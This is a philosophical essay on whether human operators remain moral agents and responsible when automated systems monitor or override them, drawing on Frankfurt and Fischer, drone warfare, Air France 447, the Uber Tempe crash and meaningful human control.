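For most of the history of philosophy, the usual view was that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have acted differently. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called this the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false.

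The usual examples in favour of the principle that a person is responsible only if she could have acted differently are threats, hypnosis and inner compulsions. Each both prevents a person from acting differently and makes her act as she does. Frankfurt asked what happens when the first effect occurs without the second. Suppose that Jones has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. But if he is a reasonable man who would have given in to the threat, and he in fact acts only on his earlier decision, Frankfurt thought he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him.

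One could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaced the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not show his hand. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide differently, Black will force him to decide and act as Black wishes, perhaps with a potion or by manipulating his brain. As it happens, Jones decides by himself to do what Black wants, and Black does nothing. The argument then runs as follows:

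1. Because of Black, Jones could not have done otherwise.
2. Black played no part in what Jones did or in why he did it. Without Black, everything would have happened in the same way.
3. A fact that does nothing to explain an action should not affect how anyone judges the person for it.
4. So Jones is responsible for what he did, although he could not have done otherwise.

Frankfurt instead proposed a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for an act if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise.

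Frankfurt added in a footnote that a machine could do Black's job. Fischer's *Responsibility and Control* (1982) describes one. A surgeon implants a device in Jones's brain, and a computer monitors him as he decides how to vote. The computer intervenes only if he leans towards the party the surgeon opposes.

A driver whose car has automatic braking is in a similar position. The computer monitors the road and the pedal, but she brakes herself, so the computer does nothing. By Frankfurt's reasoning, she is as responsible for stopping as she would be in a car without automatic braking.

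The main difference between the two cases is that Black would make Jones decide, whereas the car would only apply the brakes. The driver is like the man in John Locke's example who wakes in a locked room with somebody he has longed to see, and gladly stays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) distinguishes his staying in the room, which he could not avoid, from his deciding to stay, which he could. Similarly, the driver could not have prevented the stop, but she could have kept her foot off the pedal and let the car brake. So even a philosopher who keeps the old principle can hold her responsible for pressing the pedal.

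Systems that read brain signals are also less intrusive than Black. The engagement index in the NASA experiments changed who did the tracking but did not alter the participant's decisions. A device that did alter people's decisions would be closer to the God Machine that philosophers have imagined in arguments about moral enhancement.

Unlike Jones, who is unaware of Black, the driver also usually knows about the automatic brake. This knowledge can count against her, because it may change how she drives.

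### Guidance control

Fischer argues that responsibility requires a kind of control that does not include the power to do otherwise. In an example from *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* (Fischer, 1997), a driver turns right in a car that works properly. He guides it to the right, and he could have guided it to the left. Now suppose that, unknown to him, the steering has a fault that would send the car right in exactly the same way if he tried to turn anywhere else. He turns right as before, and the fault has no effect. He still guides the car, but he could not have guided it elsewhere.

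In Fischer's terms, the driver keeps guidance control but has lost regulative control. Fischer (1999) says in *The Value of Moral Responsibility* that people can control their behaviour without having control over it.

*Responsibility and control* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1998) describes a case in which a person, rather than a fault, limits where the car can go. Sally is driving a learner's car with dual controls, and she steers right, as her instructor wants. If she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, the instructor would have taken over and steered right. Because the instructor doesn't intervene, Sally guides the car, even though she could not have made it go anywhere else.

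Sally has less freedom than a real learner. Her instructor would overrule any other direction, safe or not, while a real instructor takes over only to prevent an accident. Most monitored operators are more like the real learner. A car that blocks dangerous lane changes still lets the driver make any safe one, at least when its sensors are right.

Guidance control requires that the process producing an action be the agent's own and that it respond to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people make such a process their own by taking responsibility for it, which includes accepting that others may fairly praise or blame them for what it leads them to do. The process may be deliberation or a habit, such as a practised driver's way of braking.

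To test whether a process responds to reasons, one keeps the same kind of process and imagines that the reasons were different. Fischer describes three degrees of responsiveness. If a driver's process is strongly responsive, she brakes whenever she has sufficient reason to. Requiring this for responsibility would excuse everyone who drives too fast while knowing better. If her process is weakly responsive, there is at least one possible situation in which she would have sufficient reason to act differently and would do so for that reason. This standard is too lenient, since a driver who would brake for a child on a red bicycle but for no other child would meet it. Fischer settles on moderate responsiveness, which requires the driver to be able to act on at least one such reason and to recognise reasons in a minimally coherent pattern.

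A further test applies to the consequences of an action. The bodily movement must come from a process that responds to reasons, and the result must depend on that movement. The way to check for dependence is to imagine that the person moved differently and that any back-up event that did not actually happen still does not happen. If the driver leaves the pedal alone and the automatic brake also stays off, the car hits the queue. The stop therefore depended on her foot movement, and she had guidance control of it.

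The third step of Frankfurt's argument justifies leaving out the back-up, which may otherwise look like a way of fixing the result in advance. The automatic brake did nothing, so it does not help to explain why the car stopped. If a device does something, one can no longer leave it out.

### When the device acts, helps or gets in the way

While the device stays idle, none of these theories gives a reason to deny that the driver acted. They differ only over how much she is responsible for. On the old principle, she is responsible for pressing the pedal but not, strictly speaking, for the car stopping, because it would have stopped anyway. On Frankfurt's view and on Fischer and Ravizza's, she is responsible for both.

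If the driver is instead reading a message on her phone and the car brakes for her, the braking is not her action on any theory. Frankfurt's defenders say much the same of Jones in the version of the story where Black steps in. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that Jones does not really choose anything in that version, because something merely happens to him.

But an automatic brake does not affect the driver's mind, and in those two seconds she is still reading and failing to brake. On Fischer's account, a person's failure to move is her own if it comes from her own reasons-responsive process. Hers probably does, since a shout from the passenger seat would have made her look up. The student pilot whose F-16 automatically pulled out of a dive over Arizona was unconscious, so no such process was operating. He was not flying the aircraft during those seconds,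 but that does not reflect on him. When he woke, he was as much a moral agent as he had been before he fainted. An automatic system can therefore take over during a gap in someone's agency without having caused that gap.

It is harder to say who acts when the driver and the car steer together. Vreugdenhil's *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* studies a system that continuously guides the driver through forces on the steering wheel. In Frankfurt's example, Black either intervenes or does nothing, so the argument gives little help here. Fischer also limits his 1997 account to results produced by a single chain of causes.

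One could extend his test by asking whether the car would have gone elsewhere if the driver had pushed the wheel differently while the guidance system kept working the same way. If the system's forces are gentle, the car would have gone elsewhere, and she has guidance control. If they are too strong for her to overcome, she is only holding a wheel that a motor is turning. The share of the force she supplies is a poor measure of her agency, because power steering can do much of the physical work while the driver determines where the car goes.

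Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, recommends thinking of people and automated systems as collaborators of unequal rank. Supervised and deferential agency, one of the forms he distinguishes, means pursuing a goal within rules while an authority watches and can step in. Responsible agency, another form, also requires the ability to understand criticism and to defend or change what one does. Nyholm argues that automated cars and military robots mostly act under the supervision of people, who start and manage what the machines do.

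Hard protection against a lane change partly reverses this order, because the car then supervises the driver. It can stop her but cannot consider her justification for changing lanes. She is still capable of acting as a responsible agent, and could explain her decision to a passenger.

A driver may also look at her phone more often than she used to because the car will brake automatically if she misses something. Suppose that on today's trip the brake, like Black, never intervenes. It still makes a difference, because without it she would have been watching the road, so the second step of Frankfurt's argument is false of her. This does not excuse her, because she could have kept her eyes on the road and she relied on the brake for a reason, even if it was a bad one. The reliance is therefore her own doing under both the old principle and guidance control.

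Often nobody decides to rely on a machine in this way. The drivers in Itoh's experiment who began to wait for the alarm before braking probably developed the habit gradually. Philosophers sometimes trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Tom cannot control his fists when he is drunk, but he chose to drink. Tracing works less well for a habit that grew over several months, because the driver may never have chosen it.

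The device may also block the right act. A driver turns the wheel to avoid a child the sensors have missed, and hard protection holds the car on its course. Fischer discusses John, who sees a child struggling in the sea, believes he could easily save it, and decides not to bother. In one version, the child would have drowned before John could reach it. In another, sharks he knows nothing about would have eaten him on the way. Fischer holds that John is responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child.

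The driver deserves credit for trying, and she is not responsible for failing to avoid the child. The old principle excuses her because she could not have steered around the child. Fischer's account does so because, while the protection was working, no movement of her hands would have changed the car's path. Frankfurt's narrower principle would also excuse a driver who knows that the car will ignore the wheel and for that reason alone does not turn it.

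A person is still a moral agent when a machine wrongly blocks their actions. The captain of Lion Air Flight 610 acted as one each time he brought the nose back up. He lost the power to make his decisions take effect, which can be a much worse loss than any Frankfurt's Jones suffers.

### The sign the device relies on

Black has to act before Jones decides, so he needs an earlier sign of what Jones will do. Frankfurt suggested that Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to choose one option and never when he is about to choose the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet built an influential dilemma objection around this sign.

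If the sign guarantees what Jones will decide, something has settled his choice in advance, and philosophers who think that nobody is responsible for a causally determined choice will deny that Jones is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee his decision, Jones could still have decided the other way after Black saw the sign and chose not to intervene, so he had an alternative. Either way, Frankfurt has not found a person who is clearly responsible and clearly without alternatives.

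In reply to the first possibility, Fischer is willing to suppose that Jones's choice is determined, and even that Jones is not responsible for it, but he denies that Black's idle machine is the reason Jones is not responsible. Cohen, in *Fischer's Deterministic Frankfurt-Style Argument*, describes this reply as an attempt to show that if determinism removes responsibility, it does not do so by removing alternatives.

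Derk Pereboom replies to the second possibility with the example of Joe, who is considering an illegal tax deduction. Joe could decide against it only if a moral reason struck him with a certain force, and even then he might cheat. A device in his brain would make him cheat if such a reason occurred to him. No such reason occurs to him, although one could have at any moment, and he cheats without the device acting. No sign guaranteed his choice, yet he could not have chosen to be honest. One could object that Joe had an alternative of a sort, because he might have let the moral reason occur to him. Alfred Mele and David Robb offer an example that needs no sign. A process in Jones's brain will produce the decision at a set moment unless he makes it himself at that moment. Critics say that blocking every other outcome in this way is hardly different from determining the choice. The Stanford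 Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus.

The dispute affects real operators less than one might expect, because the signs that machines use to predict a decision, such as a driver's glances at the mirror before a lane change, do not guarantee what the operator will do. An automatic brake does not need to predict the driver's decision, because it can wait until almost no time is left. The driver therefore has alternatives until the last moment. Kane and Widerker would have no reason to think that the idle brake excuses her, and neither would Frankfurt, who thinks that she doesn't need alternatives. If the dilemma succeeds, it weakens Frankfurt's argument but does not show that the driver lacks agency.

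Another objection comes from philosophers who agree with Frankfurt that responsibility is compatible with determinism. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* argues that his stories should not sway anyone who starts from the common-sense principle, and that they persuade people only through a bad argument. Some defenders of that principle take "could have done otherwise" to mean a general ability. A motorist stranded miles from any car can still drive in the sense that he has the skill, and Jones likewise keeps his ability to choose differently while Black does nothing. On this reading too, an idle device takes nothing away from the person it monitors, but her agency depends on an ability that she might lose over years of not using it.

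### A working life under supervision

Frankfurt's story is about one decision and a device that Jones does not know about. Suppose that an operator makes 200 decisions in a shift and the system overrules two of them. Frankfurt's argument covers the other 198 only if she would have made them in the same way, and for the same reasons, without the system. After a month, she has learnt what triggers it. She may start to brake early, or choose the least eventful route for a drone, because she does not want another intervention on her record.

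Her position then falls somewhere between that of the threatened man who panicked and that of the one who acted on his own decision. Frankfurt admitted that it can be very difficult to know which motive moved a person in such a case. A driver who brakes early to protect her score still acts for a reason, and the process behind her action still responds to reasons, so she has guidance control. But her reason for braking has changed from protecting the people in front of her to protecting her score.

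An operator who can be overridden may lose autonomy more than agency. In his chapter for O'Connor and Sandis, Fischer argues that responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. An autonomous person must also be guided from within, or listen to her own voice, a metaphor he admits is hard to make precise. An operator could therefore be responsible for everything she does in a shift but lack autonomy because she has stopped listening to her own voice.

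People often supervise one another, and most of those supervised keep their agency and autonomy. A referee watches every minute of a football match, and the players still decide where to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) similarly argues that technology in general influences what people do without determining it. So constant supervision alone cannot make operators less than agents. The purpose of the supervision and whether it ever ends seem to matter more.

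Smart Driving's *Did the trainer ensure that the pupil fully understood...*, a guide for driving instructors, suggests telling a beginner in a dual-control car that the instructor expects them to control the car and look out for other road users, but will take over in an emergency if they do not seem to be dealing with it. This supervision is temporary because the instructor is trying to make it unnecessary. Most automatic systems are not designed to do that, so an operator under permanent supervision is more like a learner who is never allowed to take the driving test.

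Agency may also need practice. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts. Guidance control requires a person to recognise reasons in a coherent pattern, which is partly a skill. A drone operator has to notice that a man on the screen is carrying a ladder rather than a weapon, and understand why that matters. If moral perception declines without use, as manual skills do on Bainbridge's account, a system that decides every hard case could slowly make its operator worse at recognising one. This is a reasonable guess, but Bainbridge's evidence concerned industrial process control, not moral judgment.

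Even if the guess is right, the operator would not stop being a moral agent. He would still have promises to keep and colleagues to treat fairly, and he would get plenty of practice at both. Similarly, a surgeon who has not operated for ten years has lost a skill but is still an agent. Nyholm defines his kinds of agency within limited domains, which seems the right way to describe the danger. Someone may be a fully responsible agent everywhere except at the console, where he can no longer tell what he ought to do. There would then be more and more reason for a device that was idle when he started the job to intervene.

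### Ulysses and the mast

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. When he begs, they tighten the ropes, and the ship sails past. The crew disobey him only because they are following his earlier order.

An operator who agrees in advance to let a machine relieve her does not perform the takeover herself, but she can still have guidance control of its consequences. Ulysses was in the same position. His crew tightened the ropes, but the safe passage was a consequence of his order. He gave it for good reasons, and without it he would have steered towards the rocks, so he meets Fischer's test for such control. A pilot who arms a recovery system before take-off also meets the test if the system later saves her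 by pulling the aircraft out of a dive while she is unconscious.

Ulysses also wanted something different once he heard the song, which raises the question of whether the crew should have obeyed his earlier orders or his later ones. Frankfurt proposed in 1971, in work that Fischer discusses in his chapter for O'Connor and Sandis, that a person acts freely when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. Before the song, Ulysses did not want his longing for the Sirens to move him, but during it he may have stopped caring whether it did. Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt that a desire about one's desires is just another desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. One could also ask why a desire should have special authority just because it came earlier.

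The earlier Ulysses has authority over the later one because he knew that the song would ruin his judgment, and it did. An operator who expects to be drowsy, drunk or short of oxygen can justify a takeover in the same way. This justification fails when the later person knows more than the earlier one. A driver who switches on lane protection on Monday and swerves around a child in the road on Tuesday has not lost her judgment. She agreed to let the car correct her lapses, and the swerve is not a lapse. But a sensor in the steering column may register much the same force from her as from a drunk driver.

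Whether a machine should let its operator override it depends partly on which human failure it is meant to prevent. If the failure is bad judgment, a safeguard the operator can override is useless, just as Ulysses' ropes would have been if he could have escaped by pulling hard. An override weakens the safeguard less when the danger is inattention, because a driver who pushes back against a stiff steering wheel has usually started paying attention. She may still be mistaken, like the driver in Itoh's experiment who pushed through the resistance and hit the car in the blind spot.

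Ulysses was also the captain. He thought the arrangement served his purposes, and he could have sailed past with wax in his ears instead. Fischer argues that a role does not always bring moral responsibility. He imagines a dean who forces a professor at gunpoint to chair the philosophy department. The professor acquires a chair's duties but would presumably not be blameworthy for neglecting them. Similarly, an operator whose employer forced him to accept a takeover system has not made its interventions his own by signing a form. An operator who signs because he needs the job is less coerced than the professor but less free than Ulysses.

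## Who is responsible when control is shared with a machine

An operator can act as a moral agent throughout her shift and still deserve little blame for an accident during it. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person for an outcome. The control condition requires that she controlled what she did. The knowledge condition requires that she knew, or should have known, what she was doing, so carelessness is not an excuse. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a driver who causes an accident by running a red light because she does not know the rule. She is still responsible, since a driver has a duty to know what a red light means.

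A machine can weaken either condition. When hard protection takes over the steering, the driver loses control of where the car goes. A drone operator may have complete control of the trigger but rely on the machine to identify the target. The handbook chapter describes a hypothetical soldier who orders a strike after a drone has searched for a suspect and reported success. Because of a manufacturing defect, the drone has found the wrong man. The soldier is responsible for the death, but most people would hold him less responsible than if he had fired a pistol himself, because he relied on information he had not gathered.

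It can be hard to say how much an operator should have known. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, explains that the controllers thought the airliner was descending towards the ship when it was climbing away. Their display did not show how fast its altitude was changing, so they had to work this out from successive readings, in their heads or on paper, during combat. Investigators found no fault in the hardware or software. The crew controlled the launch and could in principle have worked out that the airliner was climbing, but whoever left the rate of change off the display made the mistake much more likely and so shares responsibility.

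### The drone operator as a marionette

Many people assume that somebody will always answer for a drone strike as long as a human being decides to fire. Royakkers and van Est (2010) denied this. They argued that the operator's situation undermines both his knowledge and his control:

1. The operator sits thousands of miles from the people he attacks, in no danger, at a screen that looks much like a computer game.
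2. Distance and the interface make it easier to see the enemy as less than human. This leads to moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for a state in which people do harm without the guilt that would normally stop them.
3. A morally disengaged operator is not fully aware of what his decisions do to people, so he does not meet the knowledge condition.
4. His work is shifting from controlling the aircraft to monitoring it. People who believe they have little influence over an outcome are more likely to go along with a harmful decision.
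5. The machine increasingly settles the decision. It selects the information he sees and advises him what to do, and he has no time to check either. He therefore loses control as well.
6. So nobody can reasonably hold him responsible for the deaths that result.

They concluded that drone operators had become marionettes.

Much of what they wrote about lost control was prediction. They expected armed forces to replace live video with abstract images to spare operators stress, to add software that advises against unlawful attacks or refuses to carry them out, and to demand faster decisions. In their most extreme scenario, an operator kills real people while believing he is playing a game. If he had no reason to suspect the deception, he would be blameless because somebody had lied to him about the facts, whereas a real drone operator knows that he is at war.

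Cummings had described a similar effect four years earlier. She called an interface or automated recommendation a "moral buffer" when it lets people distance themselves from their actions. One of her examples is APACHE, a system that hospitals use to estimate when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation, but an overworked doctor who has often seen it predict accurately might begin to treat its estimate as the decision, and tell himself that the computer ended the patient's life support. Cummings also criticised a military mission-planning tool for using a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature.

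She cites two kinds of experiment. In one, 39 of 40 people followed incorrect automated directions, although they could have checked them against other information. In the other, the psychologist Stanley Milgram told participants to give what they believed were painful electric shocks to a stranger. When the stranger was out of sight, 35 per cent refused to continue to the end, compared with 70 per cent when he was close by.

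Milgram's participants knew, or thought they knew, that they were hurting someone in either case, so distance seems to have weakened their restraint without removing their knowledge. This is a problem for inferring ignorance from moral disengagement. Royakkers and van Est accept that the knowledge condition covers what a person should know, but they also require full awareness of the consequences, which is a much higher standard. A drone operator who has learned from training and briefings that the figures on the screen are people knows what a missile will do to them, even if he feels nothing about it. Treating that lack of feeling as an excuse would make the most callous people the least responsible.

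A moral buffer may make a doctor feel less responsible without reducing her actual responsibility. Cummings reports an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulator made fewer errors from trusting automation too readily, and did better at the task overall, than people who did not. Excusing operators because they rely on a machine might therefore make them rely on it more.

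### What drone crews report

Drone crews can be troubled by killing from a distance, which suggests that it does not feel like a game to them. Cambridge Judge Business School's *‘Cubicle’ warriors* (2021) summarises a study by Madeleine Rauch and Shahzad Ansari of 43 diaries that US Air Force drone personnel kept on their own initiative. The diaries describe strongly mixed feelings. Crews watched people for long periods before any attack and came to know their quarrels and habits. On quiet night shifts, one crew checked on the love life of a local person they had nicknamed after Kim Kardashian. Another operator wrote that he had no switch in his head for going from Pakistan to his daughter's birthday party within minutes.

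Rauch and Ansari found that operators coped in four ways. Some concentrated on a soldier's duty to protect others, some thought of the work as serving a larger good, and some accepted the disturbing aspects as part of the job. The other 14 left because none of this worked for them. Rauch and Ansari did not observe anyone denying responsibility in order to feel better.

Enemark, in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, challenges the comparison of drone operation with video games made by Royakkers and van Est, among others. Scott Swanson, who fired a missile from a drone over Afghanistan in October 2001, wrote 13 years later that he still remembered seeing a body thrown into the air, and that it had felt nothing like a video game. Brandon Bryant, who operated drone cameras and targeting lasers from 2007 to 2011, said he suffered from moral injury, the harm that comes from betraying one's own standards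 of right and wrong. Enemark suggests that the camera can lead operators to see their targets as human again.

The testimony on the other side is thin. Royakkers and van Est quote a young drone pilot who compared the work to a video game and called it cool. They also attribute to a drone operator the remark that killing people is like squashing an ant. But Andrew Tilghman, who reported that remark in the *Washington Post* in 2006, heard it from an infantryman at a patrol base south of Baghdad, so someone who kills at close range can evidently become just as numb.

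The evidence of distress is also limited. Enemark acknowledges that very few operators have spoken publicly, and those who keep diaries may be more reflective than their colleagues. He cites a study of 1,084 Air Force drone operators in which 4.3 per cent had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of personnel returning from deployment. Operators could still have suffered moral injury, since a person can be ashamed of what he did without having a medical disorder. A more serious problem is that a diary cannot establish what an operator understood in the seconds before the launch, since he might be numb when he fires and horrified that evening.

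Royakkers and van Est knew that drone crews suffered stress, so they expected armed forces to make the images more abstract. Their prediction may still come true. But an operator who is upset by what he sees on the screen is aware of it, so the reports of distress count against the claim that crews already fail the knowledge condition.

Some operators probably become numb, and whether that reduces their blame depends partly on how it happened. An operator who habitually jokes about targets to avoid thinking about them has helped to dull his own awareness, and he can be blamed for that just as a driver can be blamed for never learning what a red light means. If another operator's commanders replaced the video with coloured icons and he never saw anything else, they are more to blame than he is, though he still has some responsibility if he could have asked what the icons stood for.

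The part of the argument about machine advice and speed is stronger because it does not depend on the operator's feelings. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings reports that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, that their displays were confusing and often wrong, and that they lacked training for such a complex system. This arrangement was level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An operator may care deeply about the people in the aircraft and still have no good way to find out who they are. His excuse is real, but it depends on those conditions and doesn't cover a colleague who has watched the same house for a week.

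### Responsibility gaps

If an operator has a good excuse, there may be nobody else to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harms caused by machines that learn. The programmer cannot predict what such a machine will do after it has learned, and the user cannot control it while it acts. Matthias argued that it would therefore be unfair to blame either of them, and that the machine is not a proper target of blame. In 2007 Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons.

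A responsibility gap is different from a failure to find the culprit. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of somebody who steps in chewing gum. The person who dropped it is to blame, although nobody will ever know who it was. A responsibility gap is also different from what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which several people are responsible and it is hard to work out how much each contributed. One example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had fitted no warning light for the captain.

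*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* denies that loss of control creates a responsibility gap. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He can't control the car when it hits her, but he is responsible because he knew he might have a seizure and chose to drive. In the same way, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knowingly takes the risk that it may kill civilians, so he is responsible if it does, even if he couldn't predict when or where. The chapter accepts that there could still be a gap if nobody could have foreseen that kind of harm.

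The epileptic driver is a good counterexample to the claim that responsibility always requires control at the moment of harm. But he is to blame largely because the risk was unreasonable. If he had been free of seizures for years and his doctor had cleared him to drive, most people would call the collision a misfortune. Every driver knows that cars sometimes kill people, but that knowledge doesn't make every fatal accident somebody's fault. Knowingly taking a risk therefore makes a person what the chapter calls a candidate for blame, but whether she is to blame also depends on whether she took reasonable care.

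The chapter also argues that a gap might not matter much, since a programmer can repair a faulty system without anyone being punished, and a funeral can honour a dead soldier without a culprit. Both points are fair, but the lack of a culprit is only one kind of gap. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on teams of people and drone swarms, uses Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's classification of four. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision to the people it affected, no public body that can explain it to citizens, or nobody who was aware and capable enough to prevent the harm. A repair may prevent the next death, but the soldier's family might care less about punishment than about hearing why he died, and neither the repair nor the funeral would tell them.

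The epileptic driver also differs from most operators in having chosen to take the risk. The chapter names the user of an autonomous system as the most obvious culprit, and its examples are the occupant of a self-driving car and the commander who deploys a weapon, who both decide to use the machine. A drone operator usually works with whatever his commanders give him, and a test driver works with whatever her employer has installed. Blaming the nearest user would close the responsibility gap, but it could unfairly burden someone who decided very little.

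### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. This protects the system's reputation while damaging the operator's.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) discusses Elish's analysis of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Many people blamed the pilots, but Elish attributed the crash mainly to the interaction between the crew and the automation, an interaction that no certificate covered. The autopilot had not failed in any way its certification recognised, so the pilots were the only part of the system that could be said to have malfunctioned.

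Elish's account fits several details of the accident. The aircraft's computers normally prevented pilots from stalling it, but that protection shut off when ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The stall warning later stopped whenever the measured airspeed fell too low for the computer to treat it as valid. When a pilot responded correctly by lowering the nose, the warning started again. The co-pilots also had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Together, these details are strong evidence that the crew did not know what was happening and that others had helped cause their confusion.

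The crew may still have made mistakes. One pilot held the nose up for much of the fall, and his control stick worked. An experienced crew might have recognised the stall from the other instruments. But one can fault the pilot for pulling back on the stick and still think he bears less responsibility than his place at the controls suggests.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is a tougher test of the idea because the human operator's own conduct was harder to defend. On the night of 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed her. A safety driver in the car was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. US investigators found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing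 away from a crosswalk. The designers had also made the car wait a second before responding to a sudden emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving.

The safety driver had been looking down, and the investigators concluded that her mobile phone had distracted her. They named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. They also found that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, had done little about people's well-known tendency to stop watching a machine that seldom fails, and had not supervised its drivers effectively. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. A camera in the car recorded the driver's face, but managers rarely looked at such footage, which could have shown them before the crash that drivers were not watching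 the road. The footage later became evidence against the driver.

In 2019 a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. In 2020 a grand jury charged the driver with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Kroll and colleagues treat the driver as a moral crumple zone and cite Bainbridge's point that people make poor backups for automation. That explains why almost anyone's attention would have drifted eventually, but not the phone, which she could have left in her bag. She could brake at any time, knew that watching the road was her job, and could foresee what might happen if she didn't. So she met both conditions well enough to deserve some blame. She is a crumple zone because a court convicted only her, although engineers and managers had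 made several of the decisions that led to the death, with far more time to think about them.

### Matching responsibility to control

Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones are opposite errors in assigning blame, but the same arrangement can cause both. Engineers, managers and regulators each have a plausible excuse, so most of the responsibility seems to disappear, and the person at the controls gets the remaining blame. A good remedy has to make somebody answerable for the system without automatically choosing the operator.

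The best-known proposal is meaningful human control, an idea that began in debates about autonomous weapons. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explain the version that Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven based on guidance control. It has two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system of people and machines responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
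- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do and of its possible effects.

A system under meaningful human control should track the relevant moral reasons much as a mercury thermometer tracks temperature, with a column that rises and falls with the temperature and is unaffected by humidity. The Uber car failed this test because its response to a person in the road depended on whether she was at a crosswalk, even though her presence was about as strong a reason to brake as there could be. A drone that continued its attack after a child walked into view would also fail, unless the operator could see the child and call the attack off. The drone and operator together would then track the reason, even though the drone by itself did not.

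Tracing directs attention to people other than the operator. The engineers who decided that the car should wait a second before braking were in a better position than the driver to understand what harm the delay might cause. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want anyone who makes a morally significant decision about a system to know at the time that they are responsible for it. They also want records that allow an investigator to work back from a harmful outcome to the decisions behind it. But if a car stores every movement of the driver's eyes and nobody keeps the minutes of the meeting about braking, the records will lead the investigator to the driver.

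The concept of meaningful human control is better at closing responsibility gaps than at protecting operators. Its tracing condition requires only one person with proper understanding, so someone in a distant office can satisfy it while the operator understands very little. The condition also leaves open whose reasons should count when they conflict. A driver wants to get to work, her passenger wants to arrive safely, and the pedestrians want her to slow down. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that critics have called meaningful human control ill-defined.

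For operators, a rule from the engineer Frank Flemisch and his co-workers is more useful. It can be written as

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for what she has the authority to control, and should have authority only over what she is able to control. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. If a car alerts its driver at the last second, she has the authority to steer but not the ability to steer safely, so she should not bear full responsibility for a crash. The Patriot missile operators had the authority to veto a launch but very little ability to judge whether they should.

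Ability and responsibility can't be measured on a common scale, so the rule works only as a check on each task. It also needs an amendment for people who reduce their own ability. The Uber driver could not have reacted in time after looking at her phone for several seconds, so a strict reading of the rule would excuse her because she was distracted. A fairer test is what she could have done with reasonable care, allowing for how attention fades during long periods of watching.

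If operators are responsible only within these limits, other people must take some of the responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that machines can have ability and authority but that only people can be responsible. So when designers give a machine the authority to brake a vehicle or fire a weapon, they or the managers who deploy it should be responsible for how it uses that authority. For example, a manufacturer that installs hard protection, which drivers cannot override, should be responsible for any lane changes the system wrongly blocks.

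Both proposals may still require too much of people. Longo argues that equating responsibility with control assumes an ideal operator who can always intervene deliberately and with full knowledge of the situation. He draws on the philosopher Maureen Sie, who compares moral agents to participants in traffic. Experienced drivers do most things by habit and could not explain every glance or touch of the brake. They are still responsible because they can generally recognise the reasons that matter, respond to them as their role requires, and answer to others for what they did. On this view, responsibility requires minimal competence within an ongoing practice of praise, blame, correction and explanation.

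This is a direct reply to Royakkers and van Est. A drone operator needs to be able to recognise a civilian, hold his fire when he does, and take part honestly in the review afterwards, but he does not need to be vividly aware of every consequence at the moment he fires. Many operators can do all three, at least if their commanders give them usable displays and enough time.

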